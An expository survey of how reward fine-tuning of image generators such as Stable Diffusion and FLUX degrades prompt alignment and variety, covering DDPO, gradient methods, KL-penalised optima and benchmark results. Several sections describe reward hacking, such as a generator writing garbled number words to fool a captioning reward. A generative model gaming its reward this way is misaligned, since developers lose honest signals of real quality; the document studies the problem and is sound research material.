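# Collateral degradation from reward fine-tuning of generative models

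## How a generative model is trained against a reward

Reward fine-tuning further trains an already trained generative model so that its outputs score higher on a chosen reward. A generative model is a program that produces images, text or sound, and the reward is a number that a second program computes for each output. A developer who wants an image generator to draw fewer violent scenes, or to put readable words on shop signs, can pick a score for that quality and train the generator to raise it. The score usually goes up, but other qualities often go down, above all prompt alignment, which is how faithfully an image shows what the prompt asks for, including objects, counts, attributes and relations. Collateral degradation is a fall in a property that the reward does not measure, caused by training on that reward.

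Developers use rewards to fix problems that the original training leaves. Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, and the objective is only to make similar pictures probable. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting problems: objects in the wrong number or colour, unrequested violent or explicit content, blur and artefacts.

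### From noise and a prompt to an image

Most of these generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. A diffusion model learns to undo damage. During the original training the developers take a real image x₀, mix it with random noise ε, and train a neural network to predict the noise from the mixture:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here t is a time step, and a_t is a number that shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so the mixture goes from an almost clean picture to pure static. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static and repeatedly subtracts a little of the predicted noise, commonly fifty times. The early steps determine the layout, and the later ones add detail.

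The prompt enters at every step. A text encoder turns the words into a list of numbers, and the denoising network takes that list as a further input. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the encoder comes from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. Most systems then exaggerate the prompt's influence by a trick known as classifier-free guidance, which Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, write as follows:

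guided noise = ε(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅))

The network makes one prediction with the prompt c and another with an empty prompt ∅. The program then extrapolates from the empty-prompt prediction through the prompted one, and the scale s sets how far beyond the prompted one it goes. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

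Flow models replace the noise schedule with a straight line between image and noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the mixture as x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, where x₀ is the image and x₁ is the noise, and the network learns the velocity x₁ − x₀. Generation follows that velocity backwards from noise to image. The path is deterministic, so the same starting noise always produces the same image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the flow model used in the paper's experiments, takes 40 steps by default.

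Given a prompt, a model from either family defines a probability distribution over images, so some kinds of picture come up often, some rarely, and some almost never. The reference model is the model before reward fine-tuning, and p_ref(x) is the probability that it produces image x for that prompt. Reward fine-tuning moves probability from low-scoring images to high-scoring ones.

### Where the score comes from

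A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that gives an output a numerical score. Four kinds appear often in the literature on images.

The simplest reward model is a classifier or rating network that scores one quality. A safety classifier estimates how likely an image is to be harmful, and the LAION aesthetic predictor rates images for beauty from 1 to 10. A preference model is broader. Its makers show people two images for the same prompt, record which one they choose, and train a network to give the chosen image the higher score.

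The other two kinds apply a rule to the output of a recognition program. Liu and colleagues use an object detector to reward correct counting. The reward is 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref, where N_ref is the number of objects in the prompt and N_gen is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for five giraffes and the detector finds three, the reward is 0.6. With a text reader (optical character recognition), the reward is 1 − N_e / N_ref, or zero if that is negative. Here N_e is the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn the text in the picture into the requested text, and N_ref is the length of the requested text. If a sign should say "OPEN" and one letter is wrong, the reward is 0.75.

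All of these are proxy rewards, meaning that training optimises them in place of the quality people want. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two broad families fall short in different ways. Preference models learn from a finite set of human choices and are accurate only for images resembling that set. Rule-based rewards check a particular attribute and ignore everything else, so an ugly image of five giraffes gets full marks if the rule only checks the number of giraffes.

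### Two routes to a higher score

The first route is reinforcement learning on sampled images, which treats image generation as a series of decisions. At each step, the model uses the prompt, the time step and the half-finished image to produce a slightly cleaner image. It receives a reward only when the image is complete. Each denoising step samples from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction, so the training program can compute how probable that step was and adjust the network to make it more or less probable. Flow models lack this randomness because they generate images with a deterministic equation. Liu and colleagues add it by replacing that equation with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every time step.

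Much recent work uses GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, a method that scores several outputs for one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the loop. For one prompt, the program draws G images from different starting noise, computes the rewards R_1 to R_G, and gives image i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

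where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation about 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update then raises the probability of every denoising step that led to the third and fourth images and lowers it for the first and second, with a cap on how much any one step's probability can gain or lose from a single batch.

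This formula can cause problems in two ways. First, dividing by the spread removes the scale of the rewards, so scores of 0.502, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.508 produce the same advantages as the four scores above. Differences that may only be quirks of the reward model can therefore affect training as much as real ones. Second, each image gets a single advantage for everything in it. If the safest images in a group also happen to contain no people, the update reinforces the absence of people along with the safety.

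The second route sends the reward's gradient back through the generator. If the reward model is a neural network, the chain rule shows how to change each pixel to raise the score and, when continued back through the sampling steps, how to change the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Storing the intermediate results of fifty network calls takes a lot of memory, so they recomputed most of them when needed and trained only a small set of added weights. They found that passing the gradient through only the last step worked better than passing it through all fifty, partly, they concluded, because gradients explode over the full chain. On the LAION aesthetic score, the method was more than 200 times faster than DDPO, an early reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models.

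Gradient methods are faster because the gradient gives a direction of change for every pixel, while reinforcement learning gets only one number from each finished picture. However, they require a differentiable reward. A count of detected giraffes changes in jumps and has no useful slope, so rule-based rewards are generally used with reinforcement learning unless someone builds a smooth substitute. The choice of method doesn't change what the reward measures, and Lamba and colleagues warn that gradient methods can also overfit to the reward model if they run for too long.

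### Losing another quality, and gaming the score

Suppose a developer rewards a generator for safe images. Harmful content becomes rarer, but people specified in the prompts also start to disappear from the images. This is pure collateral degradation, because the rewarded quality has improved and another has declined. Now suppose instead that the safety classifier has a flaw and gives high scores to any image with a green tint. The generator learns to tint its images green, and the score rises while the content stays as violent as before. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises without the intended improvement, or with a loss of true quality.

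Distinguishing the two problems is useful because they need different remedies. A better safety classifier would remove the green tint, but the people would still be missing. Adding a second reward for prompt alignment might bring them back while leaving the classifier's flaw in place.

However, the literature often uses "reward hacking" for collateral degradation too. Liu and colleagues apply it whenever the reward increases while image quality or diversity declines, even if the rewarded skill has truly improved. He and colleagues give a formal definition: a proxy is hackable if some model that maximises it has a lower *true* reward than the reference model. Under this definition, a severe enough collateral loss counts as hacking if the true reward covers everything people want from a picture, but not if it covers only the quality the developer set out to improve. In their own example, a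 model trained with text-reading software as the reward produced storefront signs in noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds. The blurring is collateral degradation if people can read the signs more easily, but the score was hacked if only the software can, and one image may show both.

Telling them apart requires an independent check of the rewarded quality and a check of the other qualities. Either check can use a held-out metric, which is one that was not used as a reward in training and so can show what training changed.

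### The best response to a penalised reward

Most developers do not let the model chase the reward freely. They add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that charges the model for moving its output distribution away from the reference model's. The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖p_ref) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / p_ref(x) )

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With r(x) for the reward of image x and b for the penalty's strength, training seeks the distribution p that maximises

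(mean of r under p) − b · KL(p‖p_ref)

This problem has an exact solution:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that it needs nothing beyond the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Taking logarithms of the solution gives r(x) = b · log(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) + b · log Z. Put that in place of r in the objective, and for any distribution p whatever the objective equals

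b · log Z − b · KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when p = p*, so p* is the unique best choice. The formula is much older than generative models. Dymetman traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. He et al. and Kim et al. apply it to image generators.

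The formula multiplies each image's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. An image that the reference model could never produce stays impossible. He and colleagues observe that the new odds between two images are the old odds times exp((r₁ − r₂)/b), so if the images were equally likely before, their new odds depend only on the difference in proxy reward. With b = 0.2, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by about 1.65, and a lead of 0.6 multiplies them by about 20. Weakening the penalty by lowering b makes these factors more extreme, so 1/b measures how strongly training optimizes the reward.

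### An invented example: three people at the beach

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a safety reward scores images for the prompt "three people at the beach". The reward is based on a classifier that reacts to bare skin. The reference model produces four kinds of image.

| Kind of image | Matches the prompt? | Probability before | Reward | exp(r/0.2) | Probability after, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
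| A: three people in swimwear | yes | 0.50 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| B: three people in coats | yes | 0.20 | 0.9 | 90.0 | 0.34 |
| C: an empty beach | no | 0.20 | 1.0 | 148.4 | 0.56 |
| D: a single swimmer | no | 0.10 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 0.02 |

The mean reward rises from 0.63 to 0.91, while the share of images that match the prompt falls from 0.70 to 0.41. Both changes are larger under more pressure, which corresponds to a lower b. At b = 1, the mean reward is 0.70 and the share of matching images is 0.64. At b = 0.1, they are 0.97 and 0.27.

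Safety and prompt alignment are compatible here, since a model that drew only B would have a mean reward of 0.90 and match the prompt every time. But C scores slightly higher than B, and the objective doesn't penalize C for being empty. Drawing only B would also give a much larger KL divergence from the reference model (1.61, against 0.60 for the optimum). The KL penalty, which is meant to protect the original model's abilities, therefore discourages the one solution that fully satisfies both goals.

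The example may also involve reward hacking, depending on whether swimwear pictures are unsafe by the developer's own standard, which the table doesn't show. If they are, the gain in safety is real and the loss is purely collateral. If they are harmless and the classifier is merely crude, part of the rise from 0.63 to 0.91 is also spurious.

### How fast an ignored property changes

The example follows a general rule. Let q(x) be any property of an image that the reward leaves out, such as 1 if it matches the prompt and 0 if it does not. Write λ for 1/b. The average of q under the optimum is

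E[q] = N(λ) / Z(λ), with N(λ) = Σ p_ref(x) · q(x) · exp(λ·r(x)) and Z(λ) = Σ p_ref(x) · exp(λ·r(x))

Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor r(x) inside each sum. By the quotient rule, the derivative of E[q] is N′/Z − (N/Z)·(Z′/Z). The first piece is the average of q times r under the current distribution, and the second is the average of q times the average of r. Hence

dE[q]/dλ = E[q·r] − E[q]·E[r] = Cov(q, r)

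Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this identity in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* while explaining why chat models come to agree with users' mistakes, but the derivation is not specific to text. If an ignored property q tends to be low where r is high among the images the model currently produces, the covariance is negative and q falls as pressure increases. If q tends to be high where r is high, the covariance is positive and q rises, so rewards can also have collateral benefits. If q is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the mean reward never falls as pressure increases.

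For the beach, the average of q·r before training is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38, and the covariance is 0.38 − 0.70 × 0.63 = −0.061. Each unit of pressure therefore initially lowers the prompt match rate by about six percentage points. Linear extrapolation to λ = 5 (b = 0.2) gives a match rate of 0.395, while the exact value is 0.41.

For a yes-or-no property, the covariance simplifies to P · (1 − P) · (mean reward of images with the property − mean reward of images without it), where P is the share of images that have it. The matching beach pictures have an average reward of 0.54 and the others 0.83, and this gap causes the entire decline. Because of the factor P · (1 − P), a property that appears almost always or almost never hardly changes. If the generator had never drawn an empty beach for this prompt, training would have had none to make more common.

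The covariance is taken under the current distribution, which changes as the pressure grows. Shapira and colleagues note that at high pressure, a few rare outputs with extremely high rewards can dominate and reverse the direction of the effect. Reward hacking can be described in the same terms. Let q be the true quality that the proxy was meant to track. For ordinary images, q and the proxy agree, so their covariance is positive and q improves along with the score. Once training has moved most of the probability onto images that the reward model misjudges, the covariance can turn negative. If it does, q falls as the score rises.

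The identity assumes that training can freely choose the distribution for each prompt, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. A real generator uses one set of weights for all prompts. An update that clears people off beaches may also disturb how the model draws kitchens, even if no kitchen prompt appeared in training, and the identity doesn't account for that. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained for counting or legible text without the penalty: image quality fell on a varied set of prompts from outside the training tasks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the related point that a model can drift from its reference in directions that are unrelated to the reward and improve neither the proxy nor the true score. A negative covariance is therefore a reason to expect a loss even from flawless training, but a loss can also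 occur without one.

### The usual measures and what they miss

To find a loss, somebody has to measure the right property, and the common automatic measures for images all have gaps.

CLIPScore measures the similarity between CLIP's numerical summaries of the image and the prompt. It reflects whether the image contains roughly the right things, but it is poor at judging counts, spatial relations and which attribute belongs to which object. If the prompt asks for three people at the beach, an image with two may score about as well as an image with three.

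The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A recognition network reduces each image to a list of features, and FID is the distance between the two sets' feature averages and spreads, with lower values better. The calculation doesn't use prompts, so a generator could get a good FID with excellent images that don't match their prompts.

Three preference rewards are often used both to train models and to evaluate them. HPS, the Human Preference Score, is a network trained on people's choices between images; its second version draws on 798,090 choices, according to Lamba and colleagues. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPS made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic, so a higher score is no evidence of realism. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on the Pick-a-Pic collection of user choices, combines prompt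 alignment and visual quality into one number, so a gain in quality can hide a loss in alignment. ImageReward was trained on 137,000 expert comparisons of images for the same prompt and agreed with human preferences better than earlier automatic metrics did. According to He and colleagues, however, all learned rewards are unreliable for images unlike those they were trained on, and reward fine-tuning tends to produce such images.

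None of the three can detect diversity collapse, in which a model's outputs converge on a narrow set of similar results, because each scores one image at a time. A hundred copies of one excellent picture would all score highly.

Using several preference rewards together can still leave degradation undetected. Kim and colleagues tested direct noise optimisation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the noise used to generate each picture until its PickScore rises. PickScore rose from 0.218 to 0.289. HPS and ImageReward, which the method had not optimised, also rose, but the LAION aesthetic score fell from 5.23 to 5.08. Checking only HPS and ImageReward would not have revealed that drop. Liu and colleagues suspect a similar overlap between metrics in their results, where a model trained on PickScore without a penalty lost variety while the quality metrics held steady.

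## Rewards for file size, beauty and counting in the first experiments

Some early experiments on reward fine-tuning used rewards simple enough to check against the pictures by eye. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four rewards, one at a time, using denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). They wanted to show that reinforcement learning could raise such scores at all, and chose not to study what happens when training goes too far, so the side effects appear mostly in sample images and appendices, with few numbers.

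### The four rewards

Two of the rewards are based on the file size of each image when saved as a JPEG at a fixed 512 by 512 pixels. One favours small files (compressibility) and the other favours large files (incompressibility). File size was a convenient test because captions rarely mention it, so a prompt cannot reliably specify it. The prompts were animal names drawn at random from the 398 animal categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

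The third reward is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which applies a linear formula to CLIP's numerical summary of the image. Its makers fitted it to 176,000 human ratings, and most of the top-rated images were artworks. For this reward, the prompts came from a shorter list of 45 common animals. Neither the predictor nor the file-size measure takes the prompt as an input.

The fourth reward is for prompt alignment. LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, gets each image together with the question "what is happening in this image?" A second program then compares LLaVA's answer with the prompt, using a measure called BERTScore recall. It represents every word by a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, finds the closest word in the description for each word in the prompt, and averages the similarities:

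recall = (1/m) · Σ_i max_j sim(prompt word i, description word j)

where m is the number of words in the prompt. A description that covers the whole prompt scores highly, and extra details in the description cost nothing. The prompts paired the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes.

### How DDPO trains

Each round of the more effective of the two DDPO variants works as follows.

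1. The program generates 256 images, with 50 denoising steps each, and stores every half-finished image and the probability of every step.
2. The reward program scores the finished images.
3. The program subtracts from each score the running average for that prompt and divides by the running standard deviation. This puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale. (GRPO computes both figures afresh within each group of images.)
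4. The program splits the images into four batches of 64 and updates the weights once per batch, making the steps that led to above-average images more probable.
5. The updated model generates new images, and the loop starts again.

For an image with normalised reward A, the update in step 4 follows the gradient

Σ_t [p_new(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)] · ∇ log p_new(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · A

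The ratio corrects for using images generated by slightly older weights. Clipping removes a step from the update once its ratio has moved more than 0.0001 from 1 in the direction the reward pushes it.

Training changes only the denoising network. The text encoder stays frozen, so prompts are encoded as before, and any loss of prompt alignment must come from how the denoising network uses the encodings.

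DDPO has no KL penalty. Black and colleagues instead looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the images visibly deteriorated. Their sample pictures therefore show each reward's effect before the damage became visible.

### What happened to the pictures

Under the compressibility reward, backgrounds disappeared and the animals became smooth. Under the incompressibility reward, the images filled with sharp edges and fine noise. Both changes occur because JPEG stores flat areas in few bytes and fine texture in many. A picture of a zebra on a blank background still matches the prompt "zebra", so the images initially lose scenery and detail rather than prompt alignment.

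The aesthetic reward turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings, which is unsurprising given that artworks dominate the top of the predictor's scale. Black and colleagues didn't ask people whether the drawings were more beautiful, so it is hard to tell whether they were or only resembled highly rated art. The loss is easier to identify, because somebody who types "wolf" may want a photograph, and the predictor's score doesn't account for that. The original aesthetic scores also need some caution because the first implementation of this reward had a bug, according to Clark and colleagues, who obtained corrected results from the DDPO team. The corrected version reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images.

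The LLaVA reward improved prompt alignment, at least for the animals and activities in the experiment. The original model never drew "a dolphin riding a bike" successfully, but the fine-tuned model learned to. Training on this prompt alone would have produced no successful images to reinforce. Black and colleagues conclude that the skill transferred from other prompts. Using one set of weights for all prompts was helpful in this case.

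Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, though the reward wasn't designed to favour cartoons. Black and colleagues offer two explanations. Animals doing human activities may be more common in cartoons than in photographs in the original training data, so a shift towards cartoons makes the prompt easier to satisfy. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise the content of cartoons more easily. In both cases cartoon style has a positive covariance with the reward, so training makes it more common. If the first explanation is right, cartoons match the prompt more often and the gain in reward is real. If the second is right, a photograph that matches equally well gets a lower score, and part of the gain is spurious. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

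The changes spread beyond the training prompts. The aesthetic model scored higher on 38 animals it had not trained on and, to a lesser degree, on 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. The alignment model improved on new activities such as "taking an exam". This helps users who want the rewarded quality everywhere, but an unwanted change of style can spread the same way.

On the paper's project page, Black and colleagues write that longer training eventually destroyed all meaningful image content under every objective. The page illustrates this only for the two file-size rewards, where the end point is easy to predict because a blank canvas makes a tiny file and random static makes a huge one. Neither image contains an animal, but the reward still measures file size accurately. A similar collapse under the aesthetic or LLaVA reward would be worse, because it would mean that the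 reward model gives high scores to pictures with no recognisable content.

Black and colleagues do report a held-out metric in one appendix. They trained a model with ImageReward on four prompts ("a green colored rabbit", "four wolves in the park", "a dog and a cat" and "a dog on the moon") and tracked the LAION aesthetic score of its images. The score had started to fall for the wolves within 25,000 scored images. They call this significant over-optimisation for one prompt, though neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

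### A written number in place of a count

Black and colleagues also used the LLaVA reward on prompts of the form "n animals", where n is a number. The generator began to draw text that loosely resembled the number. One picture shows eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas".

This earns a high score because no part of the reward counts anything. LLaVA describes the picture in a sentence, and the recall formula checks whether the sentence contains words close to "six" and "turtles". The score is the same whether LLaVA got "six" by estimating the number of animals correctly or by picking it up from writing in the image. Goh and colleagues had described this weakness, in which writing in a picture can override what the picture shows, in 2021 and called it a typographic attack.

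Black and colleagues don't explain why training favoured the lettering over a correct count. A plausible reason is that even badly misspelt words raised the score a little, so training could improve the lettering gradually, while drawing exactly six turtles requires control over the layout of the whole picture.

The turtles are a case of reward hacking because the counting score went up even though there are eight turtles, which is the wrong number. The compressed images are not a case of reward hacking, because the reward measured file size, which was also the intended quality, and the files did get smaller. But the images lost other content, such as grass, sky and fur, and this loss is collateral degradation.

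A reward that locates and counts the animals, like the object detector Liu and colleagues later used, would give no credit for the word "six" itself. Measuring file size more accurately, however, would not restore the backgrounds.

The evidence for the counting exploit consists of sample pictures, which show that it can happen. Black and colleagues don't report how often the generator wrote the number, or whether it drew the right number of animals more often than before fine-tuning.

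### Faster training and near-identical images

Later in 2023, two groups used the faster gradient-based method, and the loss of variety became much more obvious. Clark and colleagues used the same 45 animal prompts and aesthetic predictor. Their images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures.

They tried two ways to prevent this. The first was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training so that the generator cannot depend on any one of them. The images still collapsed, even with 95% of the units switched off. They then added a reward for differences between images in the same batch. This increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and produced overly stylised pictures.

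The collapse is expected with this reward, because the predictor ignores the prompt. The same picture scores highest for "cat" and for "whale", so without a penalty, a generator that always drew that picture would get the highest possible average score.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) came close to this extreme in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their method, AlignProp, and sent the gradient back through all the denoising steps, the model lost both variety and prompt alignment, drawing the same image for every prompt within two training epochs. To prevent this, they sent the gradient back through a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, at each update.

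With this change, AlignProp reached an average aesthetic score of 8.94 on its training animals, compared with 7.18 for DDPO and 5.73 for the original model. On new animals, the scores were 8.71, 6.82 and 5.64. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Prabhudesai and colleagues measured the loss of variety, so readers can judge its size only from their pictures.

Both groups also trained on preference rewards, which depend on the prompt, and prompt alignment improved in some respects. Clark and colleagues combined PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic score. Their model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original did so less than half the time. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on HPS and asked paid workers which of two images was more consistent with the text. They chose AlignProp's image over the original model's in 65.6% of 500 responses. This is stronger evidence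 than a rise in another reward model's score, because people made the judgement. But the result is an average over all the prompts, so it could hide losses in particular skills such as counting.

Clark and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes drew richly detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The preference rewards usually favour detail, and the model had generalised this to prompts where it was unwanted.

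They also ran a small safety experiment that resembles the invented beach example. They fine-tuned the generator using a classifier for explicit content as the reward, and gave it the prompt "swimsuit". Before training, most images showed people wearing swimsuits. Afterwards, the images showed empty swimsuits laid flat. These images still match the prompt, because it didn't mention people. If the prompt had been "a woman in a swimsuit", the same change would have been a failure of prompt alignment.

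Clark and colleagues compared three ways of limiting such effects: a KL penalty, stopping early, and multiplying the added weights by a number below 1 after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. They trained on HPS and used PickScore as the held-out metric. Scaling the weights worked best, and it takes only one training run, while each strength of the KL penalty requires a separate run.

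### Comparing models at the same aesthetic score

These results make it hard to tell which training method does the least collateral damage, because AlignProp reached a reward of 8.94 and DDPO reached 7.18. If AlignProp's pictures look more alike, the method may be worse, or the difference may come from its higher reward.

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning methods at the same reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor with AlignProp, DDPO and their own method, TDPO. They then compared images from models whose images scored within 0.1 of 7, using the same random seed for every model.

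Comparing models at the same mean reward is fair because mean reward tracks how strongly training has optimized for the reward. A model with a higher score would often show more collateral change even if its method were no worse. At equal scores, the comparison shows how much each method degrades other qualities for the same gain.

The idealised theory predicts no difference between methods at a matched score. For a given reference model and reward, the optimal distributions differ only in the strength of the KL penalty, and each mean reward corresponds to one strength. If DDPO, AlignProp and TDPO all reached such optima, they would produce the same distribution of images at a score of 7. Any systematic difference must therefore come from the training procedure, such as how often it updates the weights or how it assigns credit to the denoising steps.

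Zhang and colleagues did see differences between the methods on animal prompts. AlignProp's images had a fixed painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs, with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". TDPO produced both painterly and photographic images, with more varied backgrounds. The original DDPO paper, by contrast, shows drawings. Zhang and colleagues used the later PyTorch code, and the bug in the first aesthetic runs might explain the difference, though none of these papers tests this.

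Zhang and colleagues tested prompt alignment with four prompts not used in training: "A green colored rabbit" for colour, "Four wolves in the park" for count, "A cat and a dog" for composition and "A dog on the moon" for location. They report that TDPO's images followed the prompts better than those of the other fine-tuned models in all four respects. This suggests that an aesthetic reward can damage prompt alignment, and that how much depends partly on the fine-tuning method.

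The evidence is thin, however, because Zhang and colleagues used only four prompts and judged the images by eye. They support their judgement by plotting scores from other reward models against the aesthetic score during training. These curves extend the matched comparison to many score levels, but a higher preference score doesn't show that an image contains four wolves.

### Why TDPO might do less damage

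DDPO rewards only the finished image. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ignoring the intermediate denoising steps encourages overfitting. TDPO adds a critic, a small network that predicts the final reward from a partly denoised image. The signal for each denoising step is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. TDPO also updates the weights separately for each denoising step, making 100 updates per epoch, compared with two in the standard DDPO code.

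Zhang and colleagues also ran DDPO with 100 updates per epoch to test whether more frequent updates explained the result. This version learned faster than standard DDPO but did worse on the other reward models at the same training reward, so TDPO's advantage doesn't come from frequent updates alone.

They attribute part of the remaining damage to primacy bias, the tendency of a reinforcement-learning system to overfit its earliest experiences and then fail to adjust. They looked for it by dividing the critic's neurons into active ones, which respond to the inputs, and dormant ones, which don't. Earlier reinforcement-learning research had found that dormant neurons limit what a network can learn and that resetting them to random starting values helps.

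In TDPO, by contrast, resetting the dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse, as measured by ImageReward. Resetting all the neurons also made it worse, though less so. Resetting only the active neurons every ten epochs reduced it more effectively than a KL penalty did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the primacy bias lies in the active neurons and that the dormant ones limit overfitting to an imperfect reward.

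The experiment supports the claim that resetting the critic's active neurons helps, and that the benefit isn't just a result of disturbing the critic, since resetting every neuron disturbs it more and makes matters worse. The idea that the active neurons store early experience is an interpretation with less support. This account also cannot explain the loss of variety in DDPO or AlignProp, because neither has a critic, which is where Zhang and colleagues located the bias.

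### Newer models

A newer generator that Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore in 2025 also lost variety, so the problem is not limited to Stable Diffusion 1.4 or to gradients from an aesthetic predictor. The evidence for the written numbers and for the differences at a matched aesthetic score still comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Liu and colleagues rewarded counting with an object detector, so their results don't show whether a current generator would again write the number in the image if a current vision-language model scored the images.

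## Preference rewards that make images look alike

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 find that training on preference rewards such as HPS pushes a generator towards one look, and often away from the prompt. This happens even though these rewards should protect prompt alignment better than the aesthetic predictor does, since they take the prompt as an input and learn from choices people made with the prompt in view.

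### Rising scores and oversaturated images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025, *Pref-GRPO*) fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model from Black Forest Labs, using Flow-GRPO with 5,000 training prompts and eight images per prompt at each update. When they used HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed at about step 160 and the colours became severely oversaturated. They also tried UnifiedReward, a reward model built on a vision-language model, and its score rose while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

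The HPSv2 model also followed prompts less well. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, the model's overall score fell from 62.9 to 59.3 out of 100. Its score for counting fell from 71.6 to 62.8 and its score for matching attributes to objects from 42.3 to 34.8, although its score for positioning objects rose slightly. On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, its scores for shape and texture improved, while those for number and spatial arrangement got worse.

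Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image meets specific requirements. The largest drop there was in drawing the requested style, from 83.9 to 75.2, as one would expect if the model applies the same look whatever the prompt asks for. Gemini's answers matched those of the majority of human annotators on 83% of a sample of these checks, so small differences on UniGenBench are uncertain. However, the overall score on GenEval, which doesn't rely on Gemini, also fell.

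A developer who checked only the held-out preference scores would have missed all of this and concluded that the training had worked. PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20.

The UnifiedReward model's prompt alignment improved, with its GenEval score rising from 62.9 to 67.3. All the quality scores rose too, even though the images had become visibly darker, so none of the automatic scores reflected this damage.

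### Measuring the loss of variety

A benchmark has to compare many images with each other to detect convergence. Chen, Hu and colleagues built one called DivGenBench in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026. They call the convergence "preference mode collapse".

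DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four properties: the identity of the people shown, artistic style, layout, and light and tone. Each prompt specifies an attribute, such as a particular style or a "low key" photograph (a dark one with strong shadows). A model that follows these prompts has to produce varied images, so a poor result reflects a loss of both prompt alignment and variety.

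Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with Flow-GRPO, with DanceGRPO (another GRPO method for image generators) and with their own method, D²-Align.

| Measure | Original model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1, the training reward | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Identity Divergence Score (lower means more varied faces) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
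| Artistic Style Coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Spatial Dispersion Index (layout) | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Photographic Variance Score (light and tone) | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but lost the most variety, with its style coverage falling by three quarters. In the sample images, both GRPO models produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept their usual bright look when the prompt asked for a low-key or black-and-white picture. They also failed to produce some well-known characters, such as Iron Man. GenEval scores fell much more than Wang and colleagues found with the same generator and method and a closely related reward, so the size of the drop evidently depends on the details and length of training.

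Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to bias in the reward model, HPS-v2.1, which tends to give smooth, glossy images higher scores. In one example, the prompt asked for minimalism, but the generator produced an oily, over-rendered picture that HPS scored highly and a person scored low. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt given to the reward model, the glossy image's score fell.

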